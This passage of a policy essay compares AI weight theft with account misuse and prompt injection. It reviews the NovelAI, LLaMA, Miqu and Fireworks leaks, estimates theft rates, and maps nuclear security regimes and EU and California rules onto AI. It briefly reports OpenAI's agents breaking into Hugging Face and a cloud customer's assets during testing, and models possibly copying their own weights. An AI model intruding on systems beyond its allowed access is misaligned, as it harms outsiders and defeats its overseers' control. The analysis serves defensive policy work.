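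A state could also use an unreleased model on the developer's computers, but a stolen copy is safer for a long secret project because the developer can't cut off access to it.

### What the weights leave out

A thief who takes only the weights may get less than the developer's customers do. A coding product also includes instructions, tools, a way to search large files, and software that divides work among many agents. The more a product's ability comes from this surrounding system, the less the weights alone are worth. The hacking frameworks in the NCSC's warning, for example, make ordinary open models considerably more useful to attackers.

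Google DeepMind's current framework supports a modest version of this argument. When the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, it tries to add suitable "scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" (scaffolding is the software around the model) so that it also assesses the systems people are likely to build with the model. This implies that weights are only part of what makes a system capable, though they are still necessary.

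But the framework also warns that other people may work much harder than the company to get the most out of a model. A thief might therefore build a better system around the weights than the developer did. A rival developer or a state could afford to try. A fraud gang probably couldn't, but it could download a public framework for building such systems.

In the formula, a missing system lowers *v* until the thief builds a replacement, and building it adds to the cost. The missing system also gives the thief a reason to take the developer's software and research, which Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to protect as well.

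### Why frequency can't settle the ranking

If theft is rarely profitable and access costs little, attackers will abuse accounts far more often than they steal weights. But expected harm depends on the severity of attacks as well as their number, so the higher frequency of account abuse is not enough reason for a company to spend most of its money on misuse protections.

Suppose 1,000 cases of abuse a year each cause $1 million in damage, for a total of $1 billion. Suppose also that there is a 2 percent chance each year of a theft that causes $50 billion in damage. The expected harm from theft is also $1 billion a year. But the chance of going ten years without a theft is 0.98 to the power of 10, or about 82 percent, so the record for a decade would probably show 10,000 cases of abuse and no thefts.

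*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a further reason not to rely on past frequency. It points out that aviation and other dangerous industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, which doesn't work well when one failure could be irreversible. The first theft of a model's weights could be such a failure.

The weak point in this reply is that the $50 billion is as invented as the other numbers. Anyone can make theft look like the most important risk by choosing a large enough figure. At a minimum, the estimate should count only the harm that a theft adds. Google DeepMind reasons similarly about releasing models, and considers the added risk probably low if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations. If a comparable open model will be available in three months, a theft gives criminals a three-month head start, and most of the later harm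 would have happened anyway. Stealing a model that is a year ahead of anything public could add much more harm.

Abuse through an account can be irreversible too. If someone uses an API to help make a dangerous virus, closing the account afterward won't contain the virus. A company therefore needs to estimate the worst harm a model could do through either theft or account access. One successful request for help with such a virus might do more harm than a stolen copy that a spy agency uses only to read foreign email.

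## Recorded weight leaks and recorded attacks on AI applications

The weights of at least three AI models leaked between 2022 and 2024, and the public knows about all three leaks because someone posted the files online. There are many more public reports of attacks on AI applications, but these include researchers' demonstrations as well as crimes.

### Three leaked models

In November 2022, Anlatan asked GitHub to remove a project that linked to leaked software from NovelAI, its service for generating stories and images. In the takedown notice, Anlatan (2022) said that the project's owner was not authorized to access the original code, and that this was the second time it had found the same person distributing its model. It also listed 23 copies of the project that other GitHub users had made. Anlatan did not explain how the files first leaked.

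In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only through an API or a chat page, but Meta let researchers download LLaMA's weights once it had approved their requests. Within days, a link to the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public.

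Meta did not deny the leak, and it asked GitHub to take down at least one copy, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Such requests make a model harder for casual users to find, but a determined person can still get a copy saved or posted elsewhere, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The leaked LLaMA files probably came from someone with a legitimate copy. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that a researcher found them identical to Meta's official version, but that would also fit a break-in at Meta. Better evidence comes from Analytics India Magazine, which reported that the leaker had left in a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks. Meta said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process," which could describe an approved researcher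 who broke the rules or someone who lied to get approved.

The source of the third leak is clearer. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face that came close to GPT-4 on one test. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, VentureBeat reported. The copy carried a watermark and had been *quantized*, or compressed by storing each weight less precisely. Mensch commented on the post to suggest that the poster consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand the model's removal.

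Miqu therefore leaked through authorized access, and LLaMA probably did too. Better protection of Meta's and Mistral's own servers would not have prevented the leaks, because both companies had given the files to outsiders. The leaks still breached weight confidentiality, since anyone could now obtain the weights. A company that followed RAND's SL3 benchmark could not have shared its models this way, because the benchmark allows at most 20 people to copy the weights.

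Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley raised the same problem in a letter to Meta (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving them an API or a restricted environment instead. Either would have let researchers study the model without having their own copy, though with less freedom to modify it.

### Thefts, leaks and imitations

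Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two," citing LLaMA and Miqu. The two statements are compatible because Bengio and colleagues distinguish theft from leakage, and nobody has shown that either model leaked through a break-in. RAND doesn't say which case is arguable, but it is probably Miqu, because Mistral called it an old model.

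The NovelAI leak would ordinarily count as a theft if an intruder took the files. But RAND counted only the most capable models, and Bengio and colleagues cover general-purpose AI, so both counts could exclude an image generator.

Other sources use "theft" more broadly. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) applies the word to distillation through networks of accounts. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six Chinese companies had distilled American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation doesn't require a copy of the weights, but RAND includes it in its scope as mimicry.

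| What counts as an event | Public record |
|---|---|
| Confirmed theft of a general-purpose model's weights | None as of December 2025 |
| Leak of one of the most capable models of its time | One, arguably two, as of 2024 |
| Any weights that spread without the developer's permission | At least three: NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu |
| Theft, copying or mimicry | Many more, because of distillation |

Weight theft looks rare if judged by the first row and common if judged by the last. The first row is the better test of the security levels, because they mainly concern keeping the weight file itself from getting out.

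### The Fireworks breach of 2026

No theft of a frontier model's complete weights appears to have become public in 2026 either. The closest case is a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers.

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without authorization. The company first reported no sign of unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026). After an investigation, it disclosed on November 9 that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports. 林 describes the models as incomplete sets of weights. In a second breach, on October 24, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud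 provider.

This is probably a literal theft of weights, though "affected" could mean that the intruders saw the files without copying them. Fireworks does not appear to have disclosed whose models these were, how capable they were, or whether anyone could run the incomplete files. Some customers use Fireworks to run open-weight models. If the files were a customer's adaptation of such a model, a thief gained little beyond what anyone can download.

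The same breach also counts as a recorded attack on applications. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) collects the accounts of three affected customers. Uber says an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and that this did not set off Uber's alerts. Cursor says a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to records of its coding agents' work. Credentials in those records then led to a tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.

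The third customer, the office software company Notion, had transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant exposed. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 percent of workspaces were affected and that most of the transcripts had no label identifying the writer or workspace. The Fireworks breach can be counted as one incident, as two intrusions, or as at least three cases of exposed customer data.

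Other thefts from AI companies have involved code and data. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories, including source code and training data, and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. Mistral said its core systems were unaffected. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), a report for a US intelligence research agency, lists insiders accused of taking code or trade secrets from Tesla, Google and Yahoo. None of these cases shows that anyone has stolen weights.

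### Attacks on applications

The main public databases don't count attacks on AI applications separately. The AI Incident Database, which lists the Cline attack as number 1680, covers every kind of harm from AI. A CVE number, such as the one for EchoLeak, identifies a software flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it. MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, includes researchers' exercises among its case studies. Adding up the entries would count some events twice and include many that harmed nobody. Bengio and colleagues conclude that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remains limited for most risks.

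Sorting well-documented cases by whether they had victims doesn't produce a total either, but it does show which risks have led to actual harm.

| Risk | Attacks with victims | Researchers' demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of authorized access | The 2025 espionage campaign; the hacktivist with stolen keys | The AI Security Institute's tests of misuse protections |
| Prompt injection | The theft from a Grok-linked wallet; probably the Cline attack | EchoLeak and later Copilot flaws; Comment and Control; Friendly Fire |
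| Compromised integrations | Salesloft Drift; Fireworks' customers | Invariant Labs' malicious tool; Alt Security's MCP flaws |
| Internal deployment | The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's later tests of its monitoring |
| Weight leaks or theft | NovelAI; LLaMA; Miqu; incomplete models at Fireworks | Access to private models on hosting services |

Researchers at the security firm Wiz found flaws that let them reach private AI files belonging to SAP customers, as well as private models on Hugging Face, as Reese and colleagues describe. Researchers have therefore demonstrated access to weights too, although demonstrations of prompt injection are much more common.

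Stolen access has the clearest record of financial harm. In *LLMjacking*, criminals take over a company's paid access to AI models and resell it, leaving the company with the bill. Google's investigators handled several such cases in 2026. The charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in total at some organizations, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Bills from actual attacks are better evidence of harm than a success rate in a test.

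Few incidents from internal deployment are on record, but their victims include outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they also got into assets belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's technology chief confirmed this.

Prompt injection has the least recorded harm relative to its publicity. Attackers may find stolen credentials easier to use, or victims may not notice the injections. The second explanation is plausible because the only odd thing an employee targeted through EchoLeak would have seen is, at most, a broken image.

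### What goes unreported

The NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks are known because people who had the files published them. A spy agency that stole a model would keep the theft secret, and the developer would still have its own copy, so nothing would appear to be missing. The public record can therefore include most internet leaks but omit the kind of theft that worries RAND most.

Even a developer that discovers a theft may have little reason to announce it. Many laws require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but a developer that loses only its own weights often has no customers to notify. Fireworks did, because the models belonged to its customers. Its disclosure about the models came 34 days after it discovered the intrusion, so an honest early notice can also be wrong.

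Researchers, in contrast, publish demonstrations to earn bounties, build reputations or sell security products, so the number of known flaws is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Better tools for finding flaws would raise the number of known flaws even if criminals attacked no more often.

Attacks on applications also go unreported. Weeks after the Drift breach, only a small fraction of the organizations it might have affected had confirmed that it did. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. Weight theft is probably underreported more than attacks on applications, because copying a file may leave no visible damage, whereas a $100,000 bill for unauthorized use is hard to overlook.

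### No confirmed thefts in three years

Even if the record were complete, three years without a confirmed theft would not prove that theft is very rare. Suppose thefts occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is

e^(−*rt*).

At 95 percent confidence, the highest theft rate compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time. The probability of a clean record over *t* years, at *r* thefts a year, is e^(−*rt*). Setting this to 0.05 gives *rt* = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the limit is about 3/*t*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. For the three years from 2023 through 2025, the limit is about one theft a year across the whole industry.

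| Actual average rate | Chance of no thefts in three years |
|---|---|
| Two a year | 0.2% |
| One a year | 5% |
| One every two years | 22% |
| One every ten years | 74% |
| One every fifty years | 94% |

One theft a year is an upper limit, not a best estimate. The record fits lower rates better, but it provides little basis for choosing between one theft every ten years and one every fifty.

The result also applies only to thefts that become public. If the public learned of one theft in five, a record of no publicly known thefts would be compatible with up to five thefts a year. Nobody knows the true share, which is the largest uncertainty in the calculation.

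Adding 2026 changes the limit only slightly. If the Fireworks case doesn't count as a confirmed theft, nearly four years without one lower the limit to about 0.8 a year. If it does count, the rule of three no longer applies, and the highest compatible number of expected events, *m*, is the solution to e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.05. This is about 4.7 events, or 1.2 a year. Counting LLaMA and Miqu would add two more events, so a rate near one a year is quite plausible for weights that escape by any route.

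The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Models have become more valuable to steal, and AI has made hacking cheaper, while some companies have improved their defenses. Data from 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to the risk in 2027.

Despite these problems, the public record supports the conclusion that harmful attacks on applications are much more common than known thefts of weights. The hacktivist with stolen keys broke into more organizations in a month than there are weight leaks on record, and Anthropic alone banned hundreds of accounts for cyber misuse in a year. There would have to be a huge number of hidden thefts to close that gap, but only a few organizations have a frontier model to steal.

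### Harm from the known leaks

The three leaks caused little visible harm. Blumenthal and Hawley warned that criminals could use LLaMA for fraud and malware, and noted that it would write a scam letter that ChatGPT refused to write. They could already point to people using the model to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, a much milder misuse. Meta later published the weights of its next version, Llama 2, so it evidently did not think public access to such models was too dangerous. Miqu was a retrained version of Llama 2.

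But this is weak evidence about the theft of a model from 2026. LLaMA could write spam, while Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws. The leaked models also became public, so defenders could study them and no group had exclusive use. A government that secretly stole an unreleased model would have an advantage that nobody had in the three known cases.

Records of application attacks have a similar limit. The harms they describe are bills and stolen documents and identity records, which are serious but mostly within the range of ordinary cybercrime. They include no confirmed case of someone using an AI account to cause mass deaths, but a few years without one don't rule it out. A company has to test what its newest model can do to judge how bad either kind of attack could be, because the models in recorded incidents were mostly weaker.

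## How nuclear regulation separates theft, diversion and accidents

A country with nuclear plants faces three dangers that resemble those of AI: someone may steal the material, the lawful holder may turn it into weapons, or a reactor may fail by accident. Each danger has its own set of rules, which the industry calls security, safeguards and safety respectively, or the "3S" (*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, 2025). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works on all three but has a legal right to inspect only under safeguards.

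### Theft and sabotage

*Physical protection* means keeping thieves and saboteurs away from nuclear material, with guards, barriers, alarms and background checks. The main treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, came into force in 1987. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), by two IAEA advisory groups, describes the treaty's history. It originally set obligations for material in international transport, and recognized the need to protect material inside a country but gave no instructions for doing so. An amendment adopted in 2005 extended the treaty to nuclear facilities, but it didn't come into force until 2016. By September 2021 the original treaty had 160 parties and the amendment had 123.

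The practical detail is in recommendations known as INFCIRC/225. The 1975 version covered only the theft and recovery of nuclear material. The fifth revision, the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), also covers sabotage. An Australian government paper, *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, notes that the recommendations are not binding by themselves, but that some agreements between countries make following them a condition of supplying nuclear material.

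Each government writes a *design basis threat*, which describes the attackers a plant must withstand, including their numbers, weapons, explosives and inside help. The operator defends against those attackers, and the state prepares to send reinforcements against anything worse. RAND similarly defines each of its security levels by the attacker it should stop. But a government can use secret intelligence to write its design basis threat, and it requires the operator to meet it, whereas AI companies have mostly picked their own target levels.

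### Diversion by a lawful holder

Guards cannot stop the government that employs them from using plutonium for a bomb. Nuclear *safeguards* are checks that a state is not diverting material from peaceful use. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must accept these checks, and the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard terms. The checks are meant to achieve "timely detection" of a diversion and to deter it through the risk of early discovery. Inspectors' seals and cameras may also help to detect a theft, but they are not installed to prevent one.

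The basic method is accounting. Inspectors compare the material a plant should have with the material they can measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60. It should have 90 left. If measurements find 89.2, 0.8 kilograms are unaccounted for. Measurement error might explain the gap, so the IAEA gives the limits of accuracy along with the figure.

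Inspectors don't have to prove what happened to missing material, because INFCIRC/153 covers diversion "for purposes unknown." If the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't verify that nothing has been diverted, its governing board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but not on equal terms. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have voluntary agreements, and the agency draws conclusions only about selected facilities there. India, Israel and Pakistan accept checks on particular items. The system is therefore weakest in countries that already have nuclear weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, notes that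 other states have consistently objected to this unequal treatment.

### Accidents

Governments at first treated nuclear safety as a domestic matter. They changed their minds after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive material across borders. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), in force since October 1996, requires its parties to maintain a regulator, assess their plants' safety and prepare for emergencies, among other things.

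Each party to the convention reports on its own compliance. The other parties then review the report and ask questions about it at periodic meetings (IAEA, 2024). NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, counts 95 ratifications and calls the convention "incentive-based."

Safety engineers plan around a *design basis accident*, which might begin with a broken pipe or a loss of power. The operator must show that the plant could withstand it without unacceptable harm from radiation. Security planners have a harder job in one respect, because a saboteur looks for the plant's weakest point. Adaptive tests of prompt injection defenses differ from static ones in much the same way, because the attacker adjusts to the defense.

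### Two kilograms and eight kilograms

The convention on physical protection sorts material by how useful it would be for weapons. Category I, the most strictly protected, begins at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, meaning plutonium without the intense radiation of used reactor fuel. Safeguards inspectors plan around a *significant quantity*, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, Category I begins at 5 kilograms and a significant quantity is 25 kilograms.

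The two figures serve different purposes, so they are not competing estimates of how much plutonium a bomb requires. The 2-kilogram threshold determines how heavily to guard a store. Strict guarding of fairly small amounts makes sense because a thief could combine material from several sites. The 8-kilogram figure determines how large a diversion inspectors should be able to detect. A store with 3 kilograms of plutonium therefore needs Category I protection even though it holds less than half a significant quantity.

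The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." This amount allows for material lost in manufacturing, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, warns against treating it as the minimum for a weapon. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. It can't easily afford that, so the choice of threshold depends partly on its budget.

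Inspectors decide how quickly they need to detect a diversion based on the material's *conversion time*, which is how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn it into bomb components. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

### Who sets the rules and who inspects

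| | Physical protection | Safeguards | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Theft or sabotage | Diversion by the state holding the material | Accidents |
| Who sets the rules | National governments, guided by treaty and IAEA recommendations | The IAEA and each state, in a formal agreement | National governments, guided by treaty and IAEA standards |
| Who inspects | National regulators; IAEA teams by invitation | IAEA inspectors, who also check the state's own accounts | National regulators; IAEA teams by invitation |
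| How binding | The treaty binds its parties, but the detailed recommendations are voluntary | The agreement is binding and includes a right of inspection | The treaty binds its parties, but the detailed standards are voluntary |

A plausible reason for the stronger inspections under safeguards is that the government itself is the suspect, so other countries can't leave most of the checking to its regulator. They can do so for thefts and meltdowns, because a government has its own reasons to prevent those.

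### The same division applied to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some propose an "IAEA for AI," some treat advanced chips like uranium, and others borrow from the regulation of reactor safety. None of them, as Hatz describes them, matches all three nuclear regimes (for theft, diversion and accidents) to separate AI risks.

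*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes part of the comparison, likening refusal training, customer checks and government testing of AI models to the safeguards that "prevent unauthorized use" of chemical, biological and nuclear technology. It uses "safeguards" in the everyday sense, which covers locks as well as inspections.

A full mapping is therefore a test of an idea and not an established theory. It would run as follows:

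| Nuclear danger | AI counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Copying a model's weights without authorization | A spy sends the weights out of a data center |
| Diversion by a lawful holder | Misuse by a customer or by the developer | A customer uses a coding agent for espionage; an employee uses a helpful-only model to plan an attack |
| Accident | Failure of a deployed system | An agent deletes a company's database while trying to tidy it |

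The first two rows support the critics of weight security levels. Strong fences around a plutonium store don't show that the government controlling it isn't building a bomb. Likewise, SL5 protection of a model's weights is little evidence of what customers and staff do with the model.

A developer can check its customers, though it has a commercial interest in keeping them. Independent checks matter more when the developer itself might misuse a model, as they do when a government holds plutonium. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI began after the harm was done and depended on the company's cooperation, so it was closer to the reviews that nuclear regulators invite than to an IAEA inspection.

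### Where the comparison fails

#### A copied file is not missing

Material accounting can detect the theft of plutonium because the theft leaves less plutonium in the inventory. But if a thief copies a 2-terabyte weight file, the developer still has 2 terabytes, and the formula for unaccounted material gives zero. Only other evidence, such as a record of the transfer, can reveal the theft.

Copying also makes it hard to confirm that stolen weights have been fully recovered. Police who find a stolen container of plutonium can weigh the contents to check whether any is missing, but if they seize a drive with stolen weights, they can't tell how many copies exist elsewhere. Gekker and colleagues point out that the thief could redistribute the model at scale. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models,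 which spread cheaply after someone releases the weights.

Stolen weights also need hardly any conversion time, since a thief who already has suitable chips and software might be running the model within a day. The best time to detect the theft is therefore during the transfer, which a cap on outgoing data prolongs. Prevention matters even more for AI than for plutonium, where inspectors may have weeks to raise an alarm.

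Some researchers would count chips instead. Hatz describes Baker's argument that verifying AI agreements could become as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on hardware. But Sastry and colleagues, who favor controls on computing hardware, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A count of chips could help show whether a state can train or run large models, but not whether a customer is using one to write ransomware.

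#### Wide use is the product

Few organizations have a legitimate reason to hold plutonium, and inspectors look for one forbidden outcome, a nuclear explosive. An AI developer wants as many customers as it can get and prohibits many different uses. The same request to break into a network may come from a criminal or from a tester hired by the network's owner, so the developer has to work out the user's intentions, which an inspector who finds 8 kilograms of plutonium missing doesn't have to do.

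*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that nuclear inspections rely on measurable quantities and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. It adds that inspectors can verify physical material without being as capable as the people they inspect, but that this isn't true of verifying capabilities. Counting requests would be a poor substitute because requests differ so much in the harm they can do.

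Timely detection has similar limits. It can work against a long campaign, such as the 2025 espionage operation, but not when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for an international AI agency despite such objections. It notes that the first nuclear safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and became much broader later. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a complete system at the start. However, even the earliest nuclear inspectors could weigh nuclear material, and the precedent doesn't give AI inspectors a comparable unit to measure.

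INFCIRC/153's provision for non-explosive military uses might transfer better. A state may take material out of safeguards for a military purpose that its agreements allow. Submarine fuel is the usual example. The state must first explain the activity to the IAEA and promise not to use the material in nuclear explosives. The state and the agency then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, and the state keeps the agency informed of the total amount of material involved. Programs that give verified security professionals a less restricted model could similarly require a stated project, an end date and a return to normal restrictions afterward.

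#### Prompt injection fits no single regime

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, was not a theft of weights, diversion by a lawful holder, or an accident. The employee whose assistant it took over was not misusing anything, and an attacker would have planned it.

Nuclear sabotage is the closest match to an attack on a deployed AI application, because in both cases an outsider causes harm through a system that someone else operates. A nuclear plant can use walls and guards to keep saboteurs away from its vital equipment, but an email assistant has to read what strangers send, so it can't shut attackers out in the same way.

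Many of the better defenses, such as CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two, resemble safety engineering because they are designed to allow for failure. But testing them well requires a determined adversary, as in security, so a standard for prompt injection would have to combine safety and security methods, which the nuclear field developed separately.

Hatz argues that the comparison still has value despite the differences between the two fields, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right here. The problems with copying and wide use are reasons not to borrow the inspectors' methods, but they don't weaken the case for treating theft and misuse as different dangers. Prompt injection is a more serious problem for the mapping itself, because it means that three categories are too few or that their boundaries are wrong.

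### When one regime hinders another

Separate regimes still have to operate at the same plant, and a 2010 report for the IAEA describes how they can interfere with each other. Barriers that delay intruders can also delay emergency crews or stop staff from getting out. Guards may take up firing positions from which they could hit critical safety equipment. Other features serve both safety and security, such as the reactor's containment building, which holds in radiation and keeps out attackers.

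Safety and security conflict more subtly over information. *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security*, by WENRA, an association of Western European regulators, explains that safety improves when operators share the details of accidents and failures, while security depends on keeping details such as guard numbers and response times secret.

AI companies face versions of both problems. The draft SL5 Standard suggests removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the weight enclave, which helps prevent theft but makes the model harder to monitor from outside. A rule that two people must approve every change to a protected system could stop a lone engineer from shutting down a dangerous agent at night, unless the company exempts emergency stops. The conflict over information appeared in the Comment and Control case, where the companies paid for reports of the flaws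 but published no advisories.

At nuclear plants, safety and security experts coordinate in two steps. Safety experts first identify the equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and security experts then enclose it in a *vital area* with additional barriers and detection. Neither group could do this well alone. An AI company could do the same by asking the people who test its coding agents to identify the systems through which a hijacked agent might approach the weights, then having its weight security team protect those systems first.

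Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States each give one regulator responsibility for safety, security and safeguards. Australia and France divide it between two regulators. The IAEA's advisory groups accept either arrangement but want formal cooperation where the responsibilities are separate. Even a single regulator needs help from the police and intelligence agencies.

The advisory groups also conclude that separate cultures for safety and security were "necessary and useful" while security was catching up. The agency's security guidance series began only in 2006, long after safety standards were established. Now that security has its own treaties and guidance, the groups favor much closer coordination and probably a common process for writing standards.

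Full integration has proved difficult. A task force that began work in 2009 envisaged merging the two series of guidance, but they were still separate in 2023. The advisory groups doubt that merging the fundamental principles would be simple, because a state's security system needs elements that don't translate into general principles.

One of their more modest recommendations is a common glossary, because safety and security specialists use some of the same terms with different meanings. A glossary would also help in AI, where companies usually use "safeguards" to mean the filters and refusals around a model, while IAEA inspectors use the word for the means of checking on the owner.

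## How current laws, standards and company policies divide the problem

AI laws and company policies also tend to separate theft from misuse, though they do so in different ways. The European Union has one commitment for making a model safe to use and another for preventing its theft, while Anthropic now covers both in a single safety argument. Guidance on prompt injection and integrations comes mostly from technical bodies that can't enforce it.

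### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which roughly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model has such risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to in July 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. The drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

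Commitment 5 of the Code, on safety, requires signatories to take measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure," with jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as the examples. The Code suggests filters, refusal training and giving vetted users access first, but it doesn't require any one of these or define how robust is sufficient.

Commitment 6 covers security and is much more specific. A signatory first writes a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must then meet a list of objectives or explain how other measures achieve the same result. For example, it must keep a register of every device that stores the weights and set alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It must also encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and check at least every six months who has access to them.

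The Code cites RAND's 2024 report as an example of guidance that a company can compare its measures with, but does not require signatories to reach SL3 or any other RAND level. Two companies could therefore write quite different Security Goals and both comply, as long as each goal suits what that company's models can do.

The security commitment also has an unusual exemption for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense if the purpose is to keep dangerous abilities away from thieves, who would download the better model instead. But open models have recently caught up with closed ones within months, so the duty to protect a particular model could last only a short time. A company would also have to decide how to compare two models when one is better at hacking and the other at biology.

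The chapter covers models and not the AI systems that other companies build with them, but signatories must consider how their models will work inside other software, and the Code lists access to tools as a source of risk. A prompt injection that let someone attack a power grid could therefore matter under the Code, while an email assistant that leaks one company's invoices is too small a problem to count as a systemic risk.

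When signatories use models internally, the Code treats those models as possible insiders. Signatories must run them in isolated environments (sandboxes) to reduce the risk that they copy their own weights, and must check training data for tampering. They must also run lighter tests throughout development. But the Code ties the full risk assessment mainly to putting a model on the market, so a research model that its developer never sells could get only the lighter tests.

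The EU's AI Office receives each signatory's full framework and a report on each model. Outside evaluators must normally test a model too, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The rules for new models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, access to models or recalls until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

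### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it handles a list of subjects. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these include the company's practices for securing unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law therefore covers tampering, which RAND's levels do not, as well as theft. But it doesn't prescribe any particular protection, so a company could satisfy this part of the law by accurately describing weak security.

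The law constrains large developers more once they have published a framework. They must then comply with it, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one.

SB 53 also addresses internal use. The framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal risk assessments, but legislators removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Assembly analysis. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

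SB 53 covers misuse through an account if it could lead to a catastrophe. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state laws, summarizes this as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. EchoLeak and the theft of customer records through Drift probably fall well short of that. The law leaves out most application attacks because they do too little harm, even though some start with the same weakness that a far worse attack could use.

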